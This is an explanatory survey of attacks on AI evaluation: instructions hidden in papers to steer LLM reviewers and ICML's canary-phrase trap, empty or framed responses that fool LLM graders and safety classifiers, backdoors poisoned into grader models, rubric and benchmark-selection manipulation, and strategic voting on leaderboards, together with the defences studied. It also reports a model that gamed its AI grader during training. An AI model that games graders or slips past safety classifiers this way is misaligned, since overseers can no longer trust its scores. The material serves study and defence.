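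Li, Xiong and colleagues ran a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, varying the wording, position and number of repetitions of the planted passage. Wording had the largest effect, and the most effective version almost completely determined the rating. Position also had a clear effect, but repetition had no consistent one. These results suggest that testing a grader with a single planted passage shows how it responds to that passage, but not necessarily to one that is worded or placed differently.

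In Lin's trial, hidden prompts made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for critical comments. A hidden prompt also has no effect unless a reviewer gives the paper to a language model and relies on what it writes.

### Hidden instructions as a trap for reviewers

The organisers of ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, used the same weakness to find out which reviewers were doing this. They had set up two policies, one that banned language models entirely and one that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the work. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers stated which policy they wanted to follow, and authors could insist on a review without AI if they were willing to follow the ban themselves.

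*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submitted paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF for any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a review contained the two phrases, the reviewer had probably given the PDF to a model and pasted in the result.

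The two phrases are good evidence because an honest reviewer is very unlikely to use both. The dictionary's 170,000 phrases form about 14.4 billion possible pairs. A long review might happen to include ten of the phrases, and thus 45 pairs, but the chance that one of these is the pair assigned to that paper is only about one in 320 million. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging at least one of the reviews written under the ban at 0.0001. A person also checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it.

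The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted these reviews, and removed 51 reviewers from the conference because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. ICML requires each submission to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer of other papers, and 398 of the 506 held this role. The organisers rejected the 497 papers for which those people were responsible, about 2% of all submissions. (Their announcement at first linked all 506 reviewers to the rejected papers. They corrected this on 26 March.)

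The trap probably missed most violations. In trials before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the model's text, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period. The organisers say it may catch only the most careless cases. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) likewise describes it as aimed at the most blatant copying.

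An anonymous survey after the conference gives some idea of what it missed. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,486 responses from reviewers and the people who supervised them. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it didn't allow. People who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't, and many of these uses would never have put the two phrases into a review. Still, a fair number of the instructions hidden in papers would apparently reach a language model.

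#### Objections and replies

Rejecting the papers was the most severe part of the response because it punished co-authors who had reviewed nothing. ICML's *LLM Policy* had at least warned reviewers that breaking their assigned policy could get their own submissions rejected. Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* quotes a critic who predicted that the penalties "will only demotivate all the reviewers" and lead them to avoid the no-AI policy in future.

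Agarwal and colleagues reply that the organisers punished only people who had broken an explicit promise. The organisers did not assign the ban to anyone who had asked for the permissive policy. Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions, and they present the penalties as a way to protect trust among researchers. Kim and colleagues mention 486 reviewers who joined during the review period and had to accept the ban, but these people could presumably have declined the invitation.

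The organisers could have used general detectors of AI-written text instead, but those would have produced more false accusations. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classified human reviews as AI-written when the reviewer had used a model only for polishing.

Although ICML's organisers hid an instruction in papers, its *Peer-review Ethics* bans authors from any attempt to manipulate a language model through a paper's text. The organisers may reject all of an author's submissions for a violation, whether or not every author knew of it. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, warned research group leaders before the deadline that one offending paper could get all their other submissions rejected. The organisers used hidden text to request two harmless phrases, while authors used it to request a better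 rating. But a reviewer who finds hidden text in a paper may not know who put it there.

This happened when NeurIPS adopted the same method later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, saw the hidden instruction after converting a paper to another format. He rejected the paper because he thought its authors were cheating, then withdrew his objection after finding similar text in a second paper. He suspects other reviewers made the same mistake and never found out, and he argues that a trap that assumes bad faith damages the relationship reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the text in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own. She thinks such traps may remove some bad reviews but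 leave the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-written reviews without any effort. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss the details, saying that would make the method less effective. It said it was writing to every reviewer who reported the hidden text to ask them not to penalise the paper. A reviewer who gave the paper a low score without reporting the text would not receive that message.

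## Grader weaknesses that need no hidden instruction

A response can mislead an AI grader without giving it an instruction. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, separates attacks that inject a command from those that shift the verdict through the response's content. A content attack contains no instruction for a guard model or a human reader to find. It can be hard to call dishonest, because honest writers also use stock openings and long explanations.

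### When a bias becomes exploitable

Like random errors in an answer key, grading mistakes that affect every system equally mostly shrink the gaps between scores. Suppose a grader accepts a share s of good responses and a share f of bad ones. A system that gives a good response to a share p of the items has an expected score of

sp + f(1 − p),

so A's measured lead over B is

(s − f)(p_A − p_B).

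Suppose A writes 80 good explanations for the buyer's 100 written items and B writes 76, and the grader accepts 95% of good explanations and 30% of bad ones. A scores 82 and B scores 79.4. The grader is too lenient, which matters if there is a pass mark, but A is still ahead.

One party can exploit the grader if it can raise f, the share of bad explanations accepted, for its own responses alone. If B's developer finds an opening sentence that gets 60% of B's bad explanations accepted, B's score rises to 86.6 even though its explanations are no better. Any acceptance rate above about 41% would put B in front.

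*Context Over Content* (2026) told graders what might happen to the model under assessment. When the prompt mentioned retraining, Qwen2.5-72B gave an adverse verdict on about 33% of incorrect answers instead of 39%. An evaluator who used this wording for every system would make the grader more lenient towards all of them.

A grader's preference for a certain style is also a general bias until a developer learns of it and tailors answers to it. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) automates this with a bandit algorithm, which tries different style changes and returns to the ones that raise the score most. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o work 11 kinds of bias into good answers to 50 questions, and a GPT-based grader still rated the results highly. The researchers produced these answers iteratively, so the experiment shows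 that biased answers can get high ratings, but not how often such answers would occur by chance.

### Answers that contain nothing

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which "null models", programs that give the same reply to every question, topped automatic leaderboards. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) reports that researchers also found short phrases that raised the scores of almost any text, and that phrases optimised on a small model worked on larger ones such as GPT-3.5.

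Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a newer example of this kind of grader weakness by accident. They were training a model with rewards from an AI grader, which compared each answer with a reference answer. The model stopped solving the problems and wrote only a few words introducing a solution, but the grader kept marking these responses as correct.

The researchers then tested ten fixed responses on five sets of general and mathematical questions. The responses included a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock openings in several languages. None of them contains an answer, so a grader is wrong whenever it accepts one.

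| Grader | Average share accepted | Highest share for any one response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12% | 58% |
| o1 | 6% | 37% |

A system that submitted one of these responses to 40 questions it couldn't answer would gain about six marks on average with GPT-4o as the grader. How often a grader accepts these responses also depends heavily on the subject. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank response on one set of general questions, but accepted it for 58% of the problems in MATH, a mathematics test.

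Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of the empty responses, but the usual way of validating a grader, measuring its agreement with people on ordinary answers, would have missed this. On 500 ordinary answers, its agreement with people was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.90.

Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average from 67% to 51%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the grader saw only the response and the reference answer, worked well for mathematics, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on school arithmetic from 88% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and Zhao and colleagues caution that a grader often needs to see questions of this type.

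Training the grader on counterexamples worked best. The researchers took 20,000 machine-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled those sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty responses, and its agreement with people was 0.90.

Testing only ten hand-picked responses probably understates the problem. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes an automatic search that uses the grader's predictions of what text comes next. The search found sets of short sequences that produced false acceptances more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 grader-dataset pairings. The hand-picked responses did so 54% to 72% of the time. All six graders were models that anyone can download, so these results may not apply to commercial ones.

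### How much depends on the grader's prompt

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RobustJudge, a testing program that compares attacks under the same conditions. Its current version covers 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 models. Several attacks insert instructions like those hidden in essays and papers. Others submit an empty answer, repeat the answer 128 times, add fabricated reasoning or append phrases found by automated search.

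The researchers had a small model write a deliberately poor answer to each task, checked it by hand and then applied the attacks. An attack on single-score grading succeeded if it raised the score by more than any change in the answer's measured quality, and an attack on pairwise grading succeeded if the grader failed to prefer a good reference answer. On translation tasks, a combination of several hand-written tricks worked best, succeeding 95% of the time with single scores and 51% in pairwise grading. Attacks that relied on access to a model's internals often failed on other models, although the researchers gave them only a fixed amount of computing.

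These success rates are a poor guide to the size of the gain. Attacks raised GPT-5's scores 83% of the time, but only by about 1.2 points out of ten on average. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 92% and 2.6 points. One attack, which told the grader to ignore its earlier instructions, raised that model's scores by 8.6 points.

Pairwise grading was most vulnerable on open-ended tasks. Three of the attacks had an average success rate of 74% on summaries of code and 70% on summaries of text, compared with 28% to 31% on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. These rates include comparisons that the grader might have got wrong without any attack.

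The template, the fixed wording around the responses in the grader's prompt, made a surprisingly large difference. The table shows the average success of three attacks on pairwise grading of translations. The first three templates were already in common use, and the researchers developed the fourth.

| Grader | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
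| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 1% | 43% | 1% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, switching between two reputable templates changed the attack success rate by more than 40 percentage points, and by as much as 73 points for a single attack. None of the three existing templates was safest for every grader. Arena-Hard was the safest for Llama but the least safe for Mistral.

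The researchers made the fourth template by changing one component of Arena-Hard at a time, such as the criteria or the request for an explanation, and keeping the changes that made one attack less successful. Both Arena-Hard and Google Vertex did better than this template for OpenChat-3.5, the model the researchers tuned it on, although they conclude that it consistently beats the existing templates.

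A dishonest curator who knows that a favoured system's responses contain a certain trick could use these differences to choose a template on which the trick works, and the template's wording would look reasonable.

The defences that reduced attack success also interfered with normal grading. Breaking the text into unusual fragments before grading reduced the success of attacks on translation to 17%, but preserved only 30% of the grader's normal performance. Using a language model to screen responses reduced the success of these attacks to 27%, but blocked a third of honest responses. Markers around the response and reminders in the prompt left about 60% of attacks successful, roughly the same as with no defence.

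Li, Xu and colleagues also tested a commercial grading service from Alibaba. Standard attacks barely changed its scores. The researchers then added long stretches of irrelevant text to one flawed answer that they had already tuned against the service. The overall score from the service's basic version varied between about 4 and 8 out of ten, depending on the length of the text. They had only this one example, and the score did not rise steadily with length, so an attacker would have to experiment.

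### Safety graders

In many safety tests, an AI grader decides whether a model's reply to a dangerous request is harmful. If the grader marks harmful replies as safe, the test misses the defect it was meant to find.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the text around a reply could cause this. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench, a public safety benchmark, and added one of nine fixed passages before or after each reply. They left the reply itself unchanged, and eight graders judged it with and without the addition. The table shows how often three of the passages changed a correct verdict of "unsafe" to "safe". Its last row shows how often a grader contradicted itself on repeated gradings of the same text. (For Llama Guard 4, this comes from replies with a passage added.)

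| Added text | GPT-4o-mini | Llama Guard 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brief refusal before the harmful reply | 19.9% | 8.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| A claim that the material is for a university course | 1.0% | 12.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Reflections on the ethics of the request | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| No change, graded repeatedly | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

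Most of the graders were hard to sway, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 had specific weaknesses. A developer who trained a model to begin its replies with a brief refusal could have lowered the share that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful from 97% to 78%, but would not have lowered the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged harmful. The weaknesses also depended on the topic. The brief refusal changed 46% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 verdicts on malicious software.

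Repeating the grading did not help much. When the researchers took the majority of three verdicts, the brief refusal still changed 18.2% of the majority verdicts. Changing the rubric helped far more. GPT-4o-mini's original rubric already included a warning that a reply could begin with a refusal and still be unsafe. A shorter rubric, with instructions to ignore tone and framing and look only for usable harmful content, reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 19.9% to 1.7%.

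Zhou and colleagues report separately on passages that add only commentary, because a refusal or a false claim about a university course arguably changes what a reply says, not just its style. On these passages, GPT-4o-mini changed 2.1% of its correct verdicts and Llama Guard 4 changed 1.7%. The effect is small but several times larger than the graders' inconsistency on repeated gradings. The researchers used small or mid-sized general models and replies from older systems, so the results don't show how the strongest graders would do.

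*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines graders on the outputs of attacked models. The researchers used five methods to try to make four language models comply with 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. People then rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful.

Four specialised safety graders judged a selection of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Their average accuracy was only slightly better, and individual graders ranged from below 50% to just under 60%, depending on the attack and the model. Neither adjusting the threshold for calling a reply harmful nor averaging the four graders' scores solved the problem.

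The comparison with a coin flip applies to a difficult group of replies. To save labelling effort, the researchers kept only those that another AI grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People agreed with StrongREJECT on 1,437 of the 6,642 replies, or 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its distribution of ratings fits these counts.) This selection removed the plain refusals that most graders would have classified correctly, so accuracy across all replies would presumably be much higher.

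Errors on such replies can still decide a result, because some attacks make thousands of attempts and count as successful if the grader flags any one of them. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. After 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one false flag is 99.995%, even if the model never gave a harmful reply. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. It appeared to be the most successful attack in one comparison, but fell to last place when the researchers corrected for false flags. Someone could therefore make a rival's model look unsafe just by making enough attempts.

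### A grader trained to favour one system

So far the attacker has had to find a weakness in the grader, but an attacker who can alter the grader's training data can create one, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, planted backdoors in small models while training them as graders. Each training example contained an instruction, a response, a rubric and a mark from 1 to 5. In the basic attack, they inserted a trigger, such as a meaningless two-letter word, into some responses and changed the marks for those responses to 5. The grader learned to associate the trigger with the top mark. The researchers then trained a second model, the attacker's candidate, to put the trigger in every response. Other systems' responses lack the trigger, so the grader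 marks them more or less as usual.

The main experiment used 100,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. The table shows the candidate's average mark on 80 questions before and after the researchers poisoned the grader.

| What the attacker controls | Rare word as trigger | Writing style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, such as web pages that others collect and mark | 1.3 → 2.3 | 1.6 → 1.2 | 1.4 → 1.3 |
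| Text and marks, as a dishonest annotator might | 1.4 → 3.0 | 2.4 → 4.6 | 1.4 → 1.7 |
| Text, marks and the choice of examples to poison | 1.5 → 4.9 | 1.8 → 4.0 | 1.8 → 4.7 |

When the attacker had full control and used a rare word as the trigger, poisoning 1% of the examples raised the average mark from 1.4 to 4.6 and gave the candidate the top mark 81% of the time. But the researchers' main scenario for full control is a victim who downloads a grader the attacker has trained, and such an attacker has little reason to stop at 1%. An attacker who could only post text on the web achieved much less, and nothing with the two subtler triggers.

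A routine check might not reveal the backdoor. On responses without the trigger, the grader gave exactly the same mark as GPT-4o-mini 42.5% of the time before the rare-word attack with full control, and 45% afterwards. The grader was mediocre even before the attack. Some of the other attacks noticeably reduced agreement with GPT-4o-mini, especially those that used sentence structure. Triggers also worked in other parts of the grader's prompt. One in the rubric raised the average mark to 4.4, and one in the instruction raised it to 3.8.

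Tong and colleagues then poisoned 10% of the training data for two other types of grader. A toxicity grader, which checks whether prompts are safe, went from passing 45% of unsafe prompts to passing 83%, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 93%. (The 83% figure comes from the paper's detailed results; its summary gives 89%.) A document ranker, which orders search results by relevance, put the poisoned document first for 97% of 6,980 queries, compared with less than 1% for clean documents.

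#### Merging as a remedy

The researchers removed most of the effect by merging two graders trained from the same base model, one for single scores and one for pairwise choices. Merging averages the corresponding parameters:

θ_merged = αθ_1 + (1 − α)θ_2,

with α set to 0.5. For the rare-word attack with full control, the candidate's average mark fell from 4.9 to 1.6 and it no longer received any top marks. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose to 54%. This worked even though both graders were poisoned, apparently because averaging dilutes the association between the trigger and the mark.

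Further training on clean data reduced the average mark to 2.8. Adding five worked examples to the prompt reduced it only to 4.65. Merging did not help against the weakest attack, in which the attacker controlled only the text. The average mark was 2.3 before merging and 2.4 after. Merging also requires access to both graders' parameters, which buyers of a commercial service normally don't have.

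### Corrupted examples and rubrics

A curator who puts worked examples in the grader's prompt could create a similar weakness without training the grader. Suppose B tends to end its explanations with a short summary. If every example with such a summary receives full marks and the others all lose marks, the grader may start rewarding the summary itself. Students' fabricated examples can already raise marks, and the curator's examples would presumably influence the grader at least as much.

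Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) show in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* that even the balance between accepted and rejected answers in a grader's examples matters. They had Llama-3.1-8B accept or reject answers to questions about videos after seeing four worked examples. They used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and changed how many of the examples ended in acceptance. Two people judged the same answers, and another language model settled their disagreements.

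| Examples ending in acceptance | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58% | 64% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets of examples) | 55% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66% |
| 3 of 4 | 86% | 83% |
| Human judgement | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three accepting examples made the grader far too lenient, but three rejecting ones did not make it too strict. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model was already biased towards acceptance, so accepting examples increased that bias while rejecting ones first had to offset it.

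This bias is general, and the formula for A's measured lead gives its effect on a ranking. On NExT-QA with three accepting examples, the grader accepted 94% of the answers that people accepted and 76% of those they rejected. At those rates, a true lead of ten percentage points would shrink to about 1.8, which a few planted items could reverse. Both systems' scores would also rise, so a weak system could reach a pass mark.

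The evidence is limited to one small grader and one set of examples with three acceptances, and that set also had a different mix of question types. A separate test with one example found a smaller effect in the same direction. Neither test used examples chosen to favour one system, so the version with B's summaries remains untested.

There is better evidence for a targeted attack through the rubric. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, looked for rubrics that would pass a curator's validation but mislead the grader on a different type of material. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a rubric to correct a grader's mistakes. Some were real mistakes on the validation benchmark, and the others were correct verdicts on the target material that the researchers had falsely labelled as mistakes. The model's task was to improve the rubric, and it had no information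 showing that some of the labels were false.

The researchers kept only rubrics that did at least as well as the original on held-out validation examples, then chose the one that most reduced accuracy on the target material. It fell by up to 9.5% for judgements of helpfulness and 27.9% for judgements of harmlessness. The attacker needed only small samples of both types of material and permission to edit the rubric. Adding correctly marked examples, using several graders and validating on more than one benchmark all reduced the damage, but none eliminated it.

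## Choosing prompts, votes and entrants to favour one system

A test can give a misleading result even when every question is fair, every answer key is correct and the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose a curator has 1,000 sound questions. Systems A and B each answer 800 of them correctly, including 700 that both get right. To make the test harder, the curator drops every question that A answers correctly. On the remaining 200, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they scored the same on the full set. Inspecting those 200 questions one at a time would reveal nothing wrong with them.

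### Questions kept because a model fails them

Curators often have an honest reason to filter questions this way, since questions that every leading model can answer don't help to rank them. Humanity's Last Exam used such a filter. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the groups of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average scores. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of mathematical questions, accepts a question only if at most three of five named models solve it. Filtering with several models spreads the disadvantage among them, but a model outside the group may still have an advantage.

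In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how filtering affects the model used as the filter. They used 18 language models and four datasets that test inference and common sense. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions and removed the questions that the classifiers usually answered correctly. They repeated this until few such questions were left, then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

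Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and stronger filters made them harder still. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%. The model used as the filter lost the most. When the researchers filtered a test with a model's own base model, that model almost always fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose.

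The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next, though part of this may be chance. After strong filtering, the models' MNLI scores were all between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. The filters tended to keep questions that human annotators had disagreed on, so the ranking depended more on the most disputable labels.

Those models are now old and small, but Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran a related test with newer ones. Ovcharov took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and tried to remove those that a model could answer from the four options alone. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options in eight random orders, without the question, and dropped any item it got right at least five times. Without the question, Haiku picked the right option for 20% of the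 remaining 8,128 items, below the 25% expected from random guessing, but GPT-5.6 still picked it for 52%. Models whose guesses resembled Haiku's tended to lose more from the filtering, with a moderate correlation (0.58 across 11 models).

With the questions restored, however, the filter did not single out Haiku. In a sample of 600 items, Haiku scored 23 percentage points lower on the items Ovcharov had kept than on those he had dropped, and three models not used in the filtering had larger gaps. GPT-5.6 scored 96% on both groups. A filter's fairness therefore has to be measured for each test. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, tries to do this by comparing the model families it used for filtering with others.

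A curator can also change a close result without filtering by difficulty. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored five benchmarks using only the half of the questions in each on which different families of models, such as Llama and Qwen, performed most alike after an adjustment for ability. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other changed order, compared with 11% to 25% when using random halves of the same size and difficulty. There was no such difference on the fifth benchmark.

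No family gained consistently, and Zheng and Yang weren't trying to help one. An attacker would look for the half that suited a chosen system. Weighting questions instead of removing them can have a similar effect. In *How Robust are Model Rankings*, Mishra and Arunkumar (2021) gave harder film reviews more weight in a test of sentiment analysis, and eight or nine of the ten models changed position, depending on the measure of difficulty.

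### Questions that suit their contributor

A developer invited to contribute questions could submit good ones that suit its own system. Tests written by AI show that this can happen unintentionally. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each language tested, including Bemba and Aymara, and all three models translated the texts into English. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked on average between 0.09 and 0.24 of a place higher on its own texts than on its rivals'. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 of a place, and each model ranked itself first.

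Xu and colleagues attribute this bias partly to style. In languages it handles poorly, each model writes repetitive text in its own style, and then translates that kind of text better than other models do. The researchers expect less bias in languages the models handle well.

Other researchers have found no such advantage. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test on the rules for software versions, includes 60 questions proposed by each of three vendors' models. No model did significantly better on its own vendor's questions, and Gemini did 14 points worse. But GPT-4.1 scored up to 10 points higher on its vendor's questions, and 60 questions are too few to tell whether that was chance. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), four model families each generated a test, and no family had the top scorer on its own test.

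These experiments concern accidental bias, but a dishonest contributor could try hundreds of questions on both systems and submit only those that its own system answers and its rival doesn't. The wording of a question can also favour one system. Dubrovsky and Gureeva (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, reworded MMLU questions without changing their meaning and found versions that lowered one model's score more than others', enough to change rankings.

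### Why votes on other systems matter

On a pairwise leaderboard, visitors choose the prompts and cast the votes, and developers choose which systems to enter. Fleisig and colleagues studied how each group could abuse its role and traced the problem to an old election method called the Borda count. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate receives one point for every candidate ranked below it.

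The Bradley-Terry model uses votes on one pair of systems at a time. If every pair meets equally often, it ranks the systems by their total wins. Someone who votes on every pair gives each system one win for every system they like less, which is its Borda score, so the two methods share the same weaknesses.

Suppose 100 people rank three systems, 45 in the order A, B, C and 55 in the order B, A, C. B beats A by 155 points to 145. The table shows three ways to put A first.

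| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 145 | 155 | 0 |
| 11 of A's supporters falsely vote for C over B | 145 | 144 | 11 |
| People compare the systems on 11 more prompts of a kind that A handles best | 167 | 166 | 0 |
| C is a slightly weaker copy of A | 145 | 110 | 45 |

Strategic voting means casting false votes. The 11 false votes in the example don't involve A, but each takes a point from B. Strategic prompting needs no false votes, because people honestly prefer A's responses on the extra prompts.

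Strategic nomination means entering another system to help A. When only A and B compete, B wins by 55 to 45. Then C, a weaker copy of A, enters. A's supporters prefer both A and C to B, so B gains no points from them. B's supporters rank A second and C last, so A gains a point from each of them. A now wins, although no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

### Gains on real votes

Fleisig and colleagues simulated these attacks on more than 100,000 public votes covering 55 models on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena). They allowed up to 10,000 added votes or prompts, about 10% of the total, and up to ten added copies of a model.

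| Attack | What the attacker does | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Voting with recalculation | Works out before each vote which choice helps A more | 20 places |
| Voting by a simple rule | Votes for A when it appears, and otherwise for the worse response | 15 places |
| Prompting | Writes prompts in the language in which A ranks highest | 15 places |
| Nomination | Enters copies of the existing model whose presence helps A most | 15 places |
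| Nomination, then prompting | Combines the two | 45 places |

Nomination typically moved a model up by one to seven places, although one model jumped from 19th to 4th. In the combined attack, only nine models rose by more than ten places, so the gain of 45 is exceptional. The models that were easiest to move usually ranked just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores.

Recalculation produced the largest gain from false votes, but the simple rule worked better near the top of the ranking. It could lift any one of 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for recalculation. It is also easier to use, because the attacker needs to recognise only A. Gaining two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total.

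Adding as few as 500 prompts could change a model's rank. Prompts in Hungarian raised Reka Core from 33rd to 18th, and prompts in Croatian raised Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. An operator might notice a sudden increase in Croatian prompts, but the attacker can choose a less conspicuous category. When the researchers grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content, the largest gain was still 14 places.

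Honest users already produce a lopsided mix of prompts. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes that LMArena collected between April and July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, and 205 were variations on the question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". A few hundred extra prompts on a popular subject might therefore not look suspicious.

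Skewed prompts can also do harm after the vote. Researchers reuse prompts from these leaderboards to test new models offline, so a collection that favours A would also favour similar models in those tests. Fleisig and colleagues make this point but do not test it.

#### Limits of the simulations

For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't try these attacks on a live leaderboard, where an operator might detect and block the attacker. Their data comes from an older, much smaller version of the site, with models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The main text leaderboard now has more than five million votes and about 300 models.

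To estimate the effect of size, the researchers repeated the attacks on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size. Manipulating the same percentage of votes produced roughly the same gain each time, so the number of false votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total. Gaining two or three places by manipulating 2% of votes would take about 100,000 false votes on a leaderboard of five million. Some specialised leaderboards, including those for code and search, still have only about 100,000 votes.

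The voting results also assume that the attacker can tell which models wrote the anonymous responses. In a separate test, a quarter of the responses came from the model the researchers were trying to identify. When they picked the responses most likely to be from that model, they were right more than 80% of the time for most open models, whose parameters anyone can download, but only about 40% to 50% of the time for three OpenAI models. A false vote based on a wrong guess might help a rival. An attacker doesn't need to identify the models when choosing prompts or nominating entrants.

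### Giving less weight to wins by weak systems

Fleisig and colleagues propose changing the scoring to make strategic nomination less effective. Their method adapts the harmonic Borda count, in which a voter's first choice receives 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The Pacific island country of Nauru uses this variant in elections, while neighbouring Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in some of its own. They cite studies that found strategic voting and nomination in both countries, but with much less effect in Nauru.

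Leaderboard visitors don't rank every model, so the researchers first rank the models by their head-to-head results. They then multiply each win by a weight that depends on the winner's rank, r:

w = (1 − β) + β/r.

With β = 0, every win counts fully, as in the ordinary method. With β = 0.75, a win by the top model counts as 1 and a win by the tenth as 0.325. The table shows how this affected nomination. The average covers every model's best possible gain, and the last column measures agreement with the ordinary ranking, where 1 means the same order.

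| β | Largest gain (places) | Average gain (places) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

The researchers prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. An operator more worried about small, widespread gains might choose 0.5, which reduces both the largest and average gains and stays closer to the ordinary ranking. The researchers haven't tested either setting against strategic voting or prompting. To counter strategic prompting, they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

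### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Even when every vote is honest, a developer can inflate its score by privately entering several equally good versions of a model and publishing only the highest result. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of two scores will be about 6 points too high on average, the highest of ten about 15 and the highest of 27 about 20.

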